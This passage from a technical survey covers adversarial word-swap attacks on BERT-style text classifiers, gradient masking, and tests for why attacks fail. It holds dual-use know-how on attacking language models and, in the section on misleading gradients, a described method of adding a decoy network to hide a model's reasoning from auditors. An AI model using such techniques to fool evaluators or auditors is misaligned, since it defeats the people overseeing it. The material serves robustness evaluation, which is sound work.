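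T-PGD limits how much the embeddings change in total and requires the new text to be similar to the original, but it doesn't cap how many words change. It takes gradients from the attacker's own BERT model and checks only the victim's predicted label. Against a BERT classifier on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, it succeeded on 97.0% of texts. Random changes to the embeddings succeeded on 47.5%, so the gradient's direction helped.

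Against XLNet on the same dataset, T-PGD changed 14.8% of the words and GBDA changed 45.0%. The sentences average 16.5 words, so T-PGD changed about two words per sentence and GBDA about seven. GBDA used gradients from a different model in this test, so it may have changed more words than it would have with full access to XLNet. Even so, GBDA can change this many words when its edits aren't capped.

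**TextGrad.** Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, build the edit budget into the optimization. One variable $z_i$ indicates whether to change position $i$, and others indicate which candidate to use there. During optimization these variables can take any value from 0 to 1, with

$$\sum_i z_i \le k .$$

At each of 20 steps, the attack draws 20 texts using the values as probabilities, averages their gradients and updates the values. If the updated values exceed the limit, it brings them back within it. After the last step, it draws 20 more texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it can restart up to ten times.

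Independent draws can select more than $k$ positions even when the probabilities add up to $k$. For example, if $k = 3$ and six positions each have a probability of 0.5, about a third of the draws will select four or more. Hou and colleagues describe $k$ as a hard limit, so an implementation must reject any draw that exceeds it, and a tester should count the changes in the final text.

### Were the greedy failures failures of the attack?

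A stronger method can prove that a weaker attack missed an adversarial text only if both had the same search space. The comparison between GBDA and greedy synonym attacks doesn't meet this condition, because GBDA had more possible replacements and no edit budget. T-PGD's decoder can also produce words outside another attack's candidate sets.

TextGrad provides a closer comparison. Hou and colleagues gave the same candidate method to HotFlip and to a greedy search that ranks positions first. They tested all three on BERT with SST-2, at budgets from 5% to 30% of the words:

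| Budget | HotFlip | Greedy with ranked positions | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 49.2% | 56.8% |
| 15% | 39.8% | 68.5% | 77.7% |
| 20% | 49.7% | 80.8% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 90.1% | 95.8% |

At the 5% budget, greedy search failed on 82.0% of inputs, and TextGrad's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher. So in at least 16% of the greedy failures, a successful set of swaps existed within the budget and greedy search missed it. At the 25% budget, this share was at least 46% for greedy search and at least 85% for HotFlip. Errors in the first-order score may explain part of HotFlip's shortfall.

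These minimums assume that all the attacks could produce the same altered texts. TextGrad counts tokens while the other attacks count words, so it may sometimes be able to change part of a word that they would have to replace whole. The attacks also used different amounts of computation. Each TextGrad run uses 400 sampled texts to compute gradients, and restarts add more, while Hou and colleagues capped the black-box attacks at 2,000 queries. Without restarts, TextGrad's success rate at the 25% budget fell to 90.3%, only 2.5 points above greedy search.

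Interactions between words probably explain little of the gap at the 5% budget, because that budget allows only about one swap in most SST-2 sentences. The greedy search commits to highly ranked positions, so it can miss a single swap elsewhere that would succeed. Testing every permitted single swap would fix this without joint optimization.

Many of the texts that changed the classifier's prediction were not valid adversarial examples. Hou and colleagues asked people to label 100 film-review sentences that both TextGrad and BAE-R, a black-box attack, had altered successfully. On average, people gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.8% of BAE-R's. Greedy search missed texts that change the prediction, but the new prediction may have been correct for many of them.

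Exhaustive testing can check an attack's results without a stronger heuristic. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used it to check HotFlip on small convolutional classifiers of film-review sentences. They had trained these classifiers on HotFlip's adversarial examples. The attacker could replace up to three characters with those on neighbouring keys, or up to three words with synonyms.

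| Classifier | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every permitted text counts |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Word-level | 76.8% | 74.6% |

For the character-level classifier, about two-thirds of the sentences that survived HotFlip had a successful altered version within the budget, compared with about 3% for the word-level classifier. With the same number of swaps, HotFlip therefore gave a badly misleading picture of robustness at the character level but missed few vulnerable sentences at the word level. The small synonym sets probably explain much of the difference.

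Training on HotFlip examples may also have made the character-level classifier more resistant to HotFlip in particular, which would widen the gap. The experiment does not separate the effect of poor scores from that of poor combinations, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from choosing swaps one at a time.

### Evolutionary search in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's output scores. It stores each altered text as a list of swaps, combines the lists of two parents at random and then adds or revises a swap. It picks the new word from candidates that fit the context, taking the one that most favours the wrong label.

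Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE, which takes replacements from a masked language model, and with A2T, Yoo and Qi's gradient-ranking attack. On BERT with movie reviews, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 84.2%. On AG-News, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, while BAE lowered it to 81.6% and A2T to 82.9%. GAversary again changed more words than either.

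GAversary found many label changes that the other attacks missed, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. The three attacks choose from different candidate words, and GAversary has no part-of-speech rule or similarity threshold. Some of its replacements are clearly poor, such as "per" for "the". It also made more queries and had no cap on edits. It changed 20.7% of words on average, or about four in a 20-word review, compared with two or three for the other attacks.

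Its starting population also makes it hard to use with a small budget. Singh and colleagues create each starting text by applying up to five random changes, which helps the algorithm find useful combinations early. With a budget of three changes, many of these texts would exceed the limit before the search began. A fair test would need a new starting procedure, a cap on the number of changes in every later text, and the same candidate sets for all the attacks.

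## Gradient masking and misleading gradients

A search that combines swaps well can still fail if the model's gradients don't help it find the adversarial examples that exist. This problem is called gradient masking. It can arise by accident, through rounding or flat regions of the loss, or a developer can build it in.

### Three ways to lose a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences without proofs of robustness from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and sorted the causes of the masking into three forms.

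A gradient is shattered when it is missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. One defence encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, which changes in jumps rather than smoothly. An attack built for this encoding left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. A spelling corrector before a text classifier would also shatter the gradient, because looking up a corrected word has no derivative.

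Voting has a similar effect. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that adds noise inside the network, masks some words and combines several predictions. If the predictions are combined by majority vote, a swap that makes each one less confident has no effect the attacker can measure until at least one prediction changes its label. On IMDB, BERT with this defence kept 56.4% accuracy under TextFooler when it averaged the logits and 77.2% when it took a vote. TextFooler uses output scores, but a gradient attack would have the same problem because a vote count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Moon and colleagues used averaging for their main results because voting could give a false impression of robustness.

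Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. Each run uses a different random version of the model, so the gradient from one run describes only that version.

Vanishing or exploding gradients often arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, because the derivative is then a product of many factors. Thirty factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-9}$, and thirty factors of 1.5 to about 190,000. One image defence of this kind used a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it. The text counterpart would be a defence that had a language model rewrite the input several times, but choosing words at each round would already shatter the gradient. In the best-documented text case, the signal vanishes for a simpler reason, the classifier's extreme confidence.

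### Confidence that hides adversarial texts

Raina and colleagues made a classifier look robust without retraining it. They divided its logits by a temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature of 0.1 multiplies every logit, and therefore the margin between logits, by ten. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's labels do not change. The main test used a DeBERTa classifier on *Rotten Tomatoes* film reviews. With ordinary logits, the classifier was 88.96% accurate on clean text and 17.82% accurate under TextFooler. Raising its confidence left the clean accuracy unchanged but increased the accuracy under TextFooler to 54.35%.

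The attacker can undo this by choosing a new temperature. Raina and colleagues picked the one that gave the best probabilities for the true labels on a validation set, ran the attack on the rescaled model, and then tested the resulting texts on the original model. Accuracy returned to 17.82%.

They found the same pattern in models that nobody had rescaled. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that rescales each weight update to a fixed length, a step called gradient normalization. It produced an average confidence of 99.97%, and recalibration removed nearly all of its apparent robustness to TextFooler:

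| Classifier | Average confidence on clean text | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Same model, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD adversarial training | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
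| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

PGD here trains the model on small worst-case changes to the word embeddings. The table suggests that normalization causes the overconfidence. A further test supports this, since DDi-AT's average confidence was 96.98% without normalization. Normalization probably has this effect because it keeps the updates large even when the loss is almost zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

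DDi-AT can give a model some real robustness with a longer search for training examples. When Raina and colleagues used seven steps instead of three to find each example, the recalibrated model's accuracy under PWWS, another synonym attack, rose from 23.08% to 31.21%. The undefended model's accuracy was 20.42%. The longer search also reduced the model's illusory robustness.

Reusing adversarial texts made for a different model exposed little of DDi-AT's illusory robustness. The texts TextFooler generated against the ordinary classifier reduced DDi-AT's accuracy only to 52.47%.

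### How much of this is rounding?

With two labels, rescaling the logits preserves the order of the swaps in exact arithmetic, but rounding can hide the differences between them. Suppose a text has a margin of 4 and each of three swaps lowers it by 1.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true label is:

| Swaps made | Margin | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
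| 0 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.007 |

At the lower temperature, the first swap doesn't visibly change the probability, so it ties with every useless swap. An attack that keeps a swap only if the probability falls would reject the first swap. An attack that breaks ties arbitrarily may waste part of its budget on useless swaps before the probability starts to change.

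A measurement by Raina and colleagues fits this account. TextFooler and PWWS both begin by ranking words by how much each affects the probability. In exact arithmetic, the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident models should be identical, with a correlation of 1. The average correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. Raina and colleagues attribute the low correlations to noisy gradients, using "gradients" loosely to include changes in probability. Rounding is the most plausible source of the noise, because rescaling alone can't reorder the words. However, the measurement covers only the first step of each attack, so it doesn't show how many of the failures rounding caused.

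Raina and colleagues also tried the opposite, dividing the logits by a large temperature, which lowered average confidence to 50.00007%. That is above one half by about twelve times the smallest difference that 32-bit numbers can represent in that range, so rounding would erase small effects but not large ones. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 20.98%, a much smaller change than overconfidence produced. Ordinary recalibration failed on this model, but a temperature chosen to make an attack succeed on validation texts lowered accuracy under attack back to 17.82%.

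With more than two labels, rescaling can also reorder the swaps, so rounding may not be the full explanation. At a very high temperature, the true label's probability depends on how far its logit is above the average, but the attacker needs to close the gap between the true label and the runner-up. This may be why underconfidence mattered more on AG-News, which has four labels. Accuracy under TextFooler there was 31.63% for the ordinary model, 59.17% for the underconfident one and 84.79% for the overconfident one.

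TextFooler and PWWS choose swaps by output probabilities, so extending this to gradient attacks is an inference. HotFlip should have a similar problem when the classifier is extremely confident, unless the attacker uses the gradient of the margin instead of the loss.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of models that screen text for harmful content, points out that temperature scaling can neither create nor remove a label change at a threshold of 0.5. At $k = 1$, an attacker who tests every permitted swap and reads only the labels therefore finds the same successful swaps at any temperature.

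### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues found that training DeBERTa at a high temperature made it more robust, even after recalibration. They used $T = 200$, which forces the network to push its logits further apart to achieve the same loss. The recalibrated model's accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training at $T = 1$. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

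The recalibration is essential because larger logits also make the model more confident at its normal temperature. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared this kind of training at $T = 10$ with six other defences and found that it and their own variant gave the highest accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger. They ran both attacks at default settings and list no recalibration step, so some of the advantage could be masking, though Raina and colleagues' result suggests some of it is real. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" for image classifiers trained at high temperatures, specifically against gradient-based attacks that accept any wrong label, a pattern that masking could also produce.

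### Gradients that point to the wrong word

A gradient can also be large and precise but direct the attacker to words that hardly affect the prediction. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a model with such gradients. They had in mind a developer who wants to hide a classifier's reasoning from outside auditors.

They trained a small second network, the decoy, to output nearly the same value for every label, so that it would not affect predictions, and to concentrate its gradient on chosen words. They then added its outputs to those of a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The merged model gave the same label as the original classifier on 99% of sentiment inputs and 98% of inputs for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

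A function can have small values but steep slopes. For example, $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Suppose a decoy adds this function to the margin at an unimportant word, while the margin's slope at an important word is 2. For steps of length 0.5 in the right direction, the first-order score is 5 at the unimportant word and 1 at the important one, but the true effect at the unimportant word is at most 0.02.

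Wang and colleagues measured how many word swaps HotFlip needed to change a sentiment classifier's label. Their version of HotFlip replaces the word with the largest gradient, so a decoy can control which word it picks. On the original classifier, one swap was enough for 31.7% of inputs. They then merged in a decoy that concentrated the gradient on the first word. HotFlip usually wasted its first swap on that word, and 31.4% of inputs now needed two swaps. A tester with a budget of one swap would have counted many of these inputs as robust, although the classifier's predictions had barely changed.

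Stop words made a more effective decoy because a sentence contains several of them, and HotFlip targeted them all for replacement before the important words. In a stronger version, Wang and colleagues also trained the original BERT to have small gradients before merging the two networks. HotFlip then needed 6.6 swaps on average for sentiment, which would exceed a budget of two or three on a typical input.

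An auditor would struggle to find the decoy by inspecting the weights. The merged network is the same size as BERT-large and runs on its standard code, and the developer can shuffle the rows and columns of the weight matrices to hide where the networks were joined. The auditor doesn't need to find the decoy if they run the model on the swapped texts, because the decoy contributes almost nothing to the outputs.

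Averaging gradients helps only if the attacker averages over the right inputs. The first word had the largest gradient-based importance 8.3% of the time in the original sentiment model and 99.5% of the time in the merged model. Averaging over small random changes to the embeddings lowered the merged model's figure only to 98.3%, while integrated gradients, which average along a path from a baseline to the input, lowered it to 2.8%. However, the integrated-gradients figure rose to 47.8% when the original BERT had also been trained to have small gradients, so path averaging is not a complete remedy.

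### Defences that rely on chance

Random masking adds noise that can interfere with an attack. If a defence randomly masks 30% of the words on each run, the masked words' embeddings never enter the network, so their gradients are exactly zero for that run. An attacker who computes one gradient has a 30% chance of overlooking the best position. Averaging the gradients over ten runs covers nearly every word, because the chance that a given word is masked every time is about six in a million.

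Athalye and colleagues attacked an image defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced the network's accuracy to 0% under the perturbation limit they tested.

Moon and colleagues examined random masking on text. They varied the number of masked copies that the classifier averaged for each prediction:

| Words masked per copy | Attack success, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
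|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 97.95% | 99.68% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.57% | 90.84% | 93.11% | 96.27% |
| 3 | 70.05% | 86.34% | 90.08% | 92.76% |
| 4 | 65.34% | 78.86% | 79.74% | 82.64% |
| 5 | 68.35% | 86.31% | 90.70% | 96.26% |

Averaging more copies makes the classifier's scores steadier, and in every row the attack succeeded more often as copies were added. Moon and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness of random masking came from confusing the attacker. The comparison is slightly indirect because averaging more copies changes the classifier as well as the scores the attacker sees. To get steadier scores from a fixed one-copy classifier, an attacker would have to repeat each query and average the results.

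Random predictions also make it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled their full defence and ran them through it 1,000 more times. The classifier labelled most of them correctly on each run, so many of the original successes were partly luck. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an image as adversarial only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

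Robustness claims about randomized classifiers can still be true. CERT-ED's certificates, for example, bound how far any permitted edit can shift the vote, so they hold even against an attacker with perfect gradients.

### A defence that barely slowed an attack

Masked gradients do not always stop a text attack. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) tested a defence that had made image classifiers appear much more robust. Defensive distillation trains one network normally, computes its probabilities at a high temperature, and trains a second network of the same size to reproduce them at that temperature. The second network then runs at $T = 1$, which makes its predictions very confident.

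Soll and colleagues applied distillation to convolutional classifiers for news topics and Amazon film reviews. They used the gradient to decide which words to alter first. Their attack could delete adverbs, insert words, or replace words with synonyms, common misspellings and words typical of one class. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on the ordinary news classifier and 97.2% to 98.1% of the time on the distilled ones. On film reviews, distillation lowered the success rate from 98.4% to between 96.1% and 97.4%.

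They suggest that distillation does mask gradients, but that this hardly matters when the attack uses them only to rank words. This is plausible because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, and a poor ranking only delays an attack that can keep making changes. However, they did not measure the gradients, so there may have been little masking in the text networks.

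Attacks on the distilled networks needed more word changes, and this difference would matter more under a small edit budget. The mean number of changes rose from 3.52 to between 3.94 and 4.47 on news, and from 14.76 to between 17.31 and 19.29 on film reviews. The median for film reviews rose from three to four. With a limit of three changes, at least half of the successful attacks on the ordinary review classifier would still have succeeded, but no more than about half of those on the distilled ones. The distilled networks were also less accurate on clean text, so the two groups of successful attacks do not cover quite the same reviews.

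### Classifiers that nobody tried to defend

Masking seems unlikely to explain most failures on an ordinary fine-tuned text classifier. Recalibrating Raina and colleagues' ordinary DeBERTa changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points under each of four attacks. If overconfidence had hidden many adversarial texts, recalibration should have exposed some. Decoys like Wang and colleagues' are also unlikely to arise by accident, since training one requires an objective that explicitly rewards misleading gradients.

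Gradient masking can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that several networks were at least 99.9% accurate. For one of them, all 1,000 clean bubble images tested produced a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of the attack. The paper attributes this to rounding and gives the example of another image, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the logits made the attack work again. When large pixel changes were allowed, one network's accuracy under attack was 49.8% with the old loss and 0% with the new one.

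DeBERTa's average confidence on film reviews corresponds to a margin of about 3.5, far below 98. Text classifiers could come closer to 98 on very easy tasks, such as separating two topics that share little vocabulary, or after unusually long training. The training method also matters, since Raina and colleagues' ordinary DeBERTa appeared more than twice as robust when trained with gradient normalization and no adversarial training. Gradient clipping, a more common technique that shortens an update only when it is too long, left the average confidence at 97.02%.

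## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Only two results can settle why an attack failed on a given text. Another search may find an adversarial text under the same rules, which shows that the attack missed it, or an exhaustive check or a certificate may show that the search space contains none. Other tests make one explanation more or less likely.

A tester should first check for faults that would invalidate every later result, then run the searches that need little compute, and leave the compute-heavy proofs for any texts the searches leave unresolved. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected many such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mainly for image classifiers. They warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defence could probably pass every item on it.

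### Check the code and the counting

The tester should save every text the attack tries, together with its label, and then classify the saved texts again with dropout switched off. If an earlier text fooled the classifier but the attack returned a later one that didn't, the code discarded a successful attack. If a label changes on the second run, the likely cause is randomness or re-tokenization. The tester can also use the saved labels to recalculate clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack.

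These checks won't expose a wrong sign or index in the scoring code, because the attack still runs and merely picks poor swaps. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on a model that someone has deliberately made vulnerable. For word swaps, a convenient choice is a two-label classifier that averages the embeddings and applies one linear layer:

$$m = b + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top e_i .$$

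A swap with step $\delta$ changes this margin by exactly $w^\top \delta / n$, which is also its first-order score, and the changes from swaps at different positions add up. If the constraints treat each position separately, the tester can find the best $k$ swaps by taking the largest drop at each position and keeping the $k$ largest of these. If greedy HotFlip doesn't reach the same margin, the code is wrong. Passing shows that the code computes the scores correctly, but not that the scores are accurate for BERT, which is far from linear.

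### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automated six checks for gradient attacks on continuous inputs. Some of them work for word swaps with little change:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Use with word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Works at the embeddings |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Detects randomness, but not errors over a whole swap |
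| Silent success | The attack returns a failure after passing through a success | Works unchanged |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Works only for joint methods with many steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the target | Works, and also covers conversion back into words |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the size of the change | Requires wider candidate sets as well |

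Pintor and colleagues check about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions before running the full attack, since either fault would make the run useless. They try the unconstrained attack only if the ordinary one still fails and no other indicator has explained why. In one image defence with a deliberately jagged loss, predictions were unstable on all ten inputs, and the original attack had found but then discarded successful adversarial examples on 23% of images. Averaging gradients, keeping the best point and running more steps cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%.

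The instability check uses points within a distance of 0.001 to match the attack's step size. A word swap moves the embedding much further, so a stable loss near the original word doesn't show that the linear estimate is accurate for a swap. If the check sampled points as far away as a real swap, ordinary curvature would trigger it. Classifying the same text several times is a simpler way to detect randomness.

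The check for incomplete optimization suits GBDA or TextGrad, which take many small steps. A greedy attack with $k = 3$ stops when it reaches its edit budget, often while its loss is still rising. The transfer check is useful for joint methods too. If a mixture of embeddings fools the classifier but none of the texts drawn from it do, the attack is failing at the conversion to words.

### Tests with known solutions

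An attack can run without errors and still be too weak to find anything. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test for this by planting adversarial examples in an image classifier:

1. Draw random points inside the permitted region around an image, and others on its edge.
2. Keep the network's earlier layers, but train a new two-label output layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
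3. Check that it separates them perfectly. Every edge point is then an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack on the altered classifier, along with a random search that makes about as many queries.

They also scale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original logits. Otherwise the altered classifier might lack the extreme confidence that had stopped the attack.

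Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences and required an attack to find a planted example for at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of the defences failed the test. One succeeded on only 4% of images, because the code kept updating the network's normalization statistics while the attack ran. The attack passed with those statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

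Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted classifier makes no mistakes on its original images, so the test couldn't reveal this flaw. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which means the planted examples were too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if it then clearly beats random search.

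With a budget of $k = 3$ word swaps, a tester could keep BERT's encoder and train a new output layer to give a planted label to a few three-swap texts and a different label to the original text and many texts with one or two swaps. If the attack can't find any text with the planted label, its failures on the real classifier are weak evidence of robustness. If it does find one, it could still miss adversarial texts on the real classifier, which may be rarer or harder to reach than the planted ones.

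Testers can also find solutions instead of planting them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used brute force to build GPT-2 tasks with guaranteed solutions, and two attacks solved 11.1% and 3.1% of them. Huang and colleagues similarly checked every permitted text and found character swaps that HotFlip had missed.

On short sentences, a tester can measure the attack's detection rate by comparing it with exhaustive search. If exhaustive search finds adversarial texts for 50 sentences and the attack flips 35 of them, its detection rate is 70%. The rate may differ on longer sentences, where the attack has more ways to go wrong but may also have more adversarial texts to find.

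### Count the candidates and try every single swap

Next, the tester should apply all the constraints and count the replacements left at each position. A sentence with no replacements left at any position is robust under these constraints, regardless of the classifier. If many sentences are like this, the tester should check whether the constraints are sensible, because the count alone can't establish that.

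The count also shows which search spaces are small enough for the tester to check every text, which settles the question without a heuristic.

For the other sentences, the tester should run the classifier on every possible one-word swap. If one changes the label, the attack missed a solution that needed only a single swap. For HotFlip, that swap's first-order margin score then helps identify the cause. A score near zero alongside a large actual drop in the margin suggests a flat region inside the network. If the score was substantial but another swap ranked higher, curvature is the more likely explanation. If the swap ranked first by margin score but not by loss score, the problem is the choice of objective.

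If no single swap changes the classifier's prediction, the sentence is robust at $k = 1$. With a larger budget, two or more swaps together may still change the prediction.

### Use exact scores, then widen the beam

The tester should then rerun the greedy attack with the same candidates and budget, but use forward passes to measure how far each swap lowers the margin. If the new run flips a sentence that HotFlip missed, HotFlip probably failed because of errors in its first-order scores. HotFlip may also flip some sentences that the new run misses, because a swap that lowers the margin less at first can allow better swaps later. The results are therefore worth comparing sentence by sentence as well as in total.

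Widening the beam while keeping the exact scores tests the search procedure. If a beam of width eight finds an adversarial text that greedy search (width one) missed, the greedy search kept the wrong swaps. With 20 words, ten candidates each and three swaps, a beam of eight tests up to 200 + 1,520 + 1,440 = 3,160 texts. That is less than 0.3% of the search space, so the beam search can fail even when an adversarial text exists. At this sentence length, the tester can also check all 19,000 pairs of swaps, which finds any two-swap solution the beam missed.

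### Compare with random swaps at equal cost

Exact greedy search on the same sentence tests up to 570 texts, so a fair control would test 570 random texts from the same search space. Chan and colleagues' experiment had no such control.

If random search does as well as the guided attack, the guidance may be poor, or the choice of search may hardly matter because most sentences have either no adversarial texts or a great many. The result can also depend on the number of queries. Yoo and colleagues found that random order beat ranking words by masking or deletion when very few queries were allowed, because those rankings use one query per word before the attack makes a swap. The rankings did better at larger query limits.

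When random search finds no adversarial text, the number of draws limits how rare the tester can conclude such texts are. If 10,000 independent draws contain none, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the permitted texts are adversarial. In a search space of 1,159,200 texts, there could still be almost 350 adversarial ones.

### Look for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five common signs of masked gradients in image classifiers:

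- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, add that more steps should make an attack more successful, and that attacking a model directly should work better than reusing examples made for a similar model. They studied image networks trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. With some noise settings, a gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success, which made the networks look more robust than they were.

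The signs of masking don't cover every case, and Gomes calls them crude. Gomes tested an image classifier whose gradients misled a one-step attack, so its accuracy was 77% under that attack but 0% under a many-step attack. The signs missed this case because the many-step attack also does better on a model without masking. Gomes treats such a large gap between the two attacks as a further sign of masking.

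In text classification, a black-box attack beating a white-box attack is weaker evidence that the gradient is faulty. The best white-box attack should never lose, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But HotFlip uses only part of its white-box access. It relies on a linear estimate over a whole word swap, which can be wrong even when the gradient is correct. Yoo and colleagues found in 2020 that ranking words by masking or deletion did at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons on ordinary BERT and LSTM classifiers with no defence.

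If the classifier has a defence, the tester should run both the exact-score and first-order attacks on an undefended version too. Suppose the exact-score attack beats the first-order attack by 10 percentage points on the undefended model and by 40 on the defended one. Masking is then a plausible explanation, although the gap may also have widened because the defence made the loss more curved.

A small step in embedding space can help separate these causes. In the earlier example, the gradient predicted that replacing "good" with "decent" would raise the loss by 1.0, but it rose by only 0.2. Moving the embedding 1% of the way gives a predicted rise of 0.01 and an actual rise of 0.00992, so the gradient is correct at "good" and the error comes from the length of the swap. If the two numbers disagreed even at 1%, possible causes would include randomness, a bug, or a component with a jagged or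 missing derivative. A flat region would pass this check, since the predicted and actual changes would both be close to zero.

When a component has no derivative, Athalye and colleagues run it normally on the forward pass but treat it as leaving its input unchanged on the backward pass. For a spelling corrector, this means taking the gradient at the corrected text. The attack must still run its final text through the real corrector.

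**Margin attack with recalibration.** The tester repeats the attack using the gradient of the margin instead of the loss, and recalibrates any step size or threshold. New successes suggest that the earlier failures came from rounding, a fixed step size or threshold, or, with more than two labels, a loss gradient spread over the wrong labels.

Attacks that use probabilities also need recalibration, which Raina and colleagues recommend as a minimum for every robustness evaluation. For an underconfident model, the tester should instead choose the temperature that most helps an attack. Raina and colleagues tuned the temperature with a character-level attack, and the temperature they found also restored the success of word-level attacks. This tuning takes much longer because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

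For a classifier with two labels, recalibration should add little after a search that already ranks word swaps by their exact effect on the margin. If recalibration doesn't flip any predictions, the classifier's extreme confidence probably isn't why the attack fails, but flat inner layers or misleading gradients still could be.

**Raising the edit budget** $k$ can expose a bug if the success rate falls. A deterministic greedy attack with $k = 4$ begins with the same three swaps as one with $k = 3$. If it checks the label after every swap, it must flip the label of every sentence that the attack with $k = 3$ flipped, so a drop in its success rate means there is a bug. For attacks with random choices, a small drop may be chance.

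An image attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, because it can turn any image into one from another class. A text attack with unlimited synonym swaps can still fail, since the permitted words may all preserve the label. To rule this out, the tester also has to widen the candidate sets. One way is to find a sentence with the same number of tokens that the classifier labels differently, then let the attack change every position to any token. The search space now includes that sentence, so a failure must come from the attack. Success shows that the attack can cross the classifier's decision boundary with unlimited changes, but is only weak evidence of how well it works with three synonym swaps.

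One test is to create adversarial texts on a substitute model and try them on the target. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the target, such as the same classifier without its defence. The texts must obey the same budget and candidate rules as the direct attack, and should preferably fool the substitute with high confidence. Any text that also fools the target proves that the direct attack missed a solution. If transferred texts succeed more often than the direct attack, masking becomes more likely, though a weak search could also explain this. A failed transfer is poor evidence of robustness, because the two models may have different weaknesses. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, transferred texts lowered an overconfident model's accuracy, but not as far as recalibration did.

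### Certify what remains

Only the surviving sentences are worth trying to certify. A certificate must cover the same classifier, candidates and budget as the attack, so a certificate for a smoothed version of BERT doesn't apply to BERT itself. A sentence that the method can't certify stays unresolved.

### An invented example

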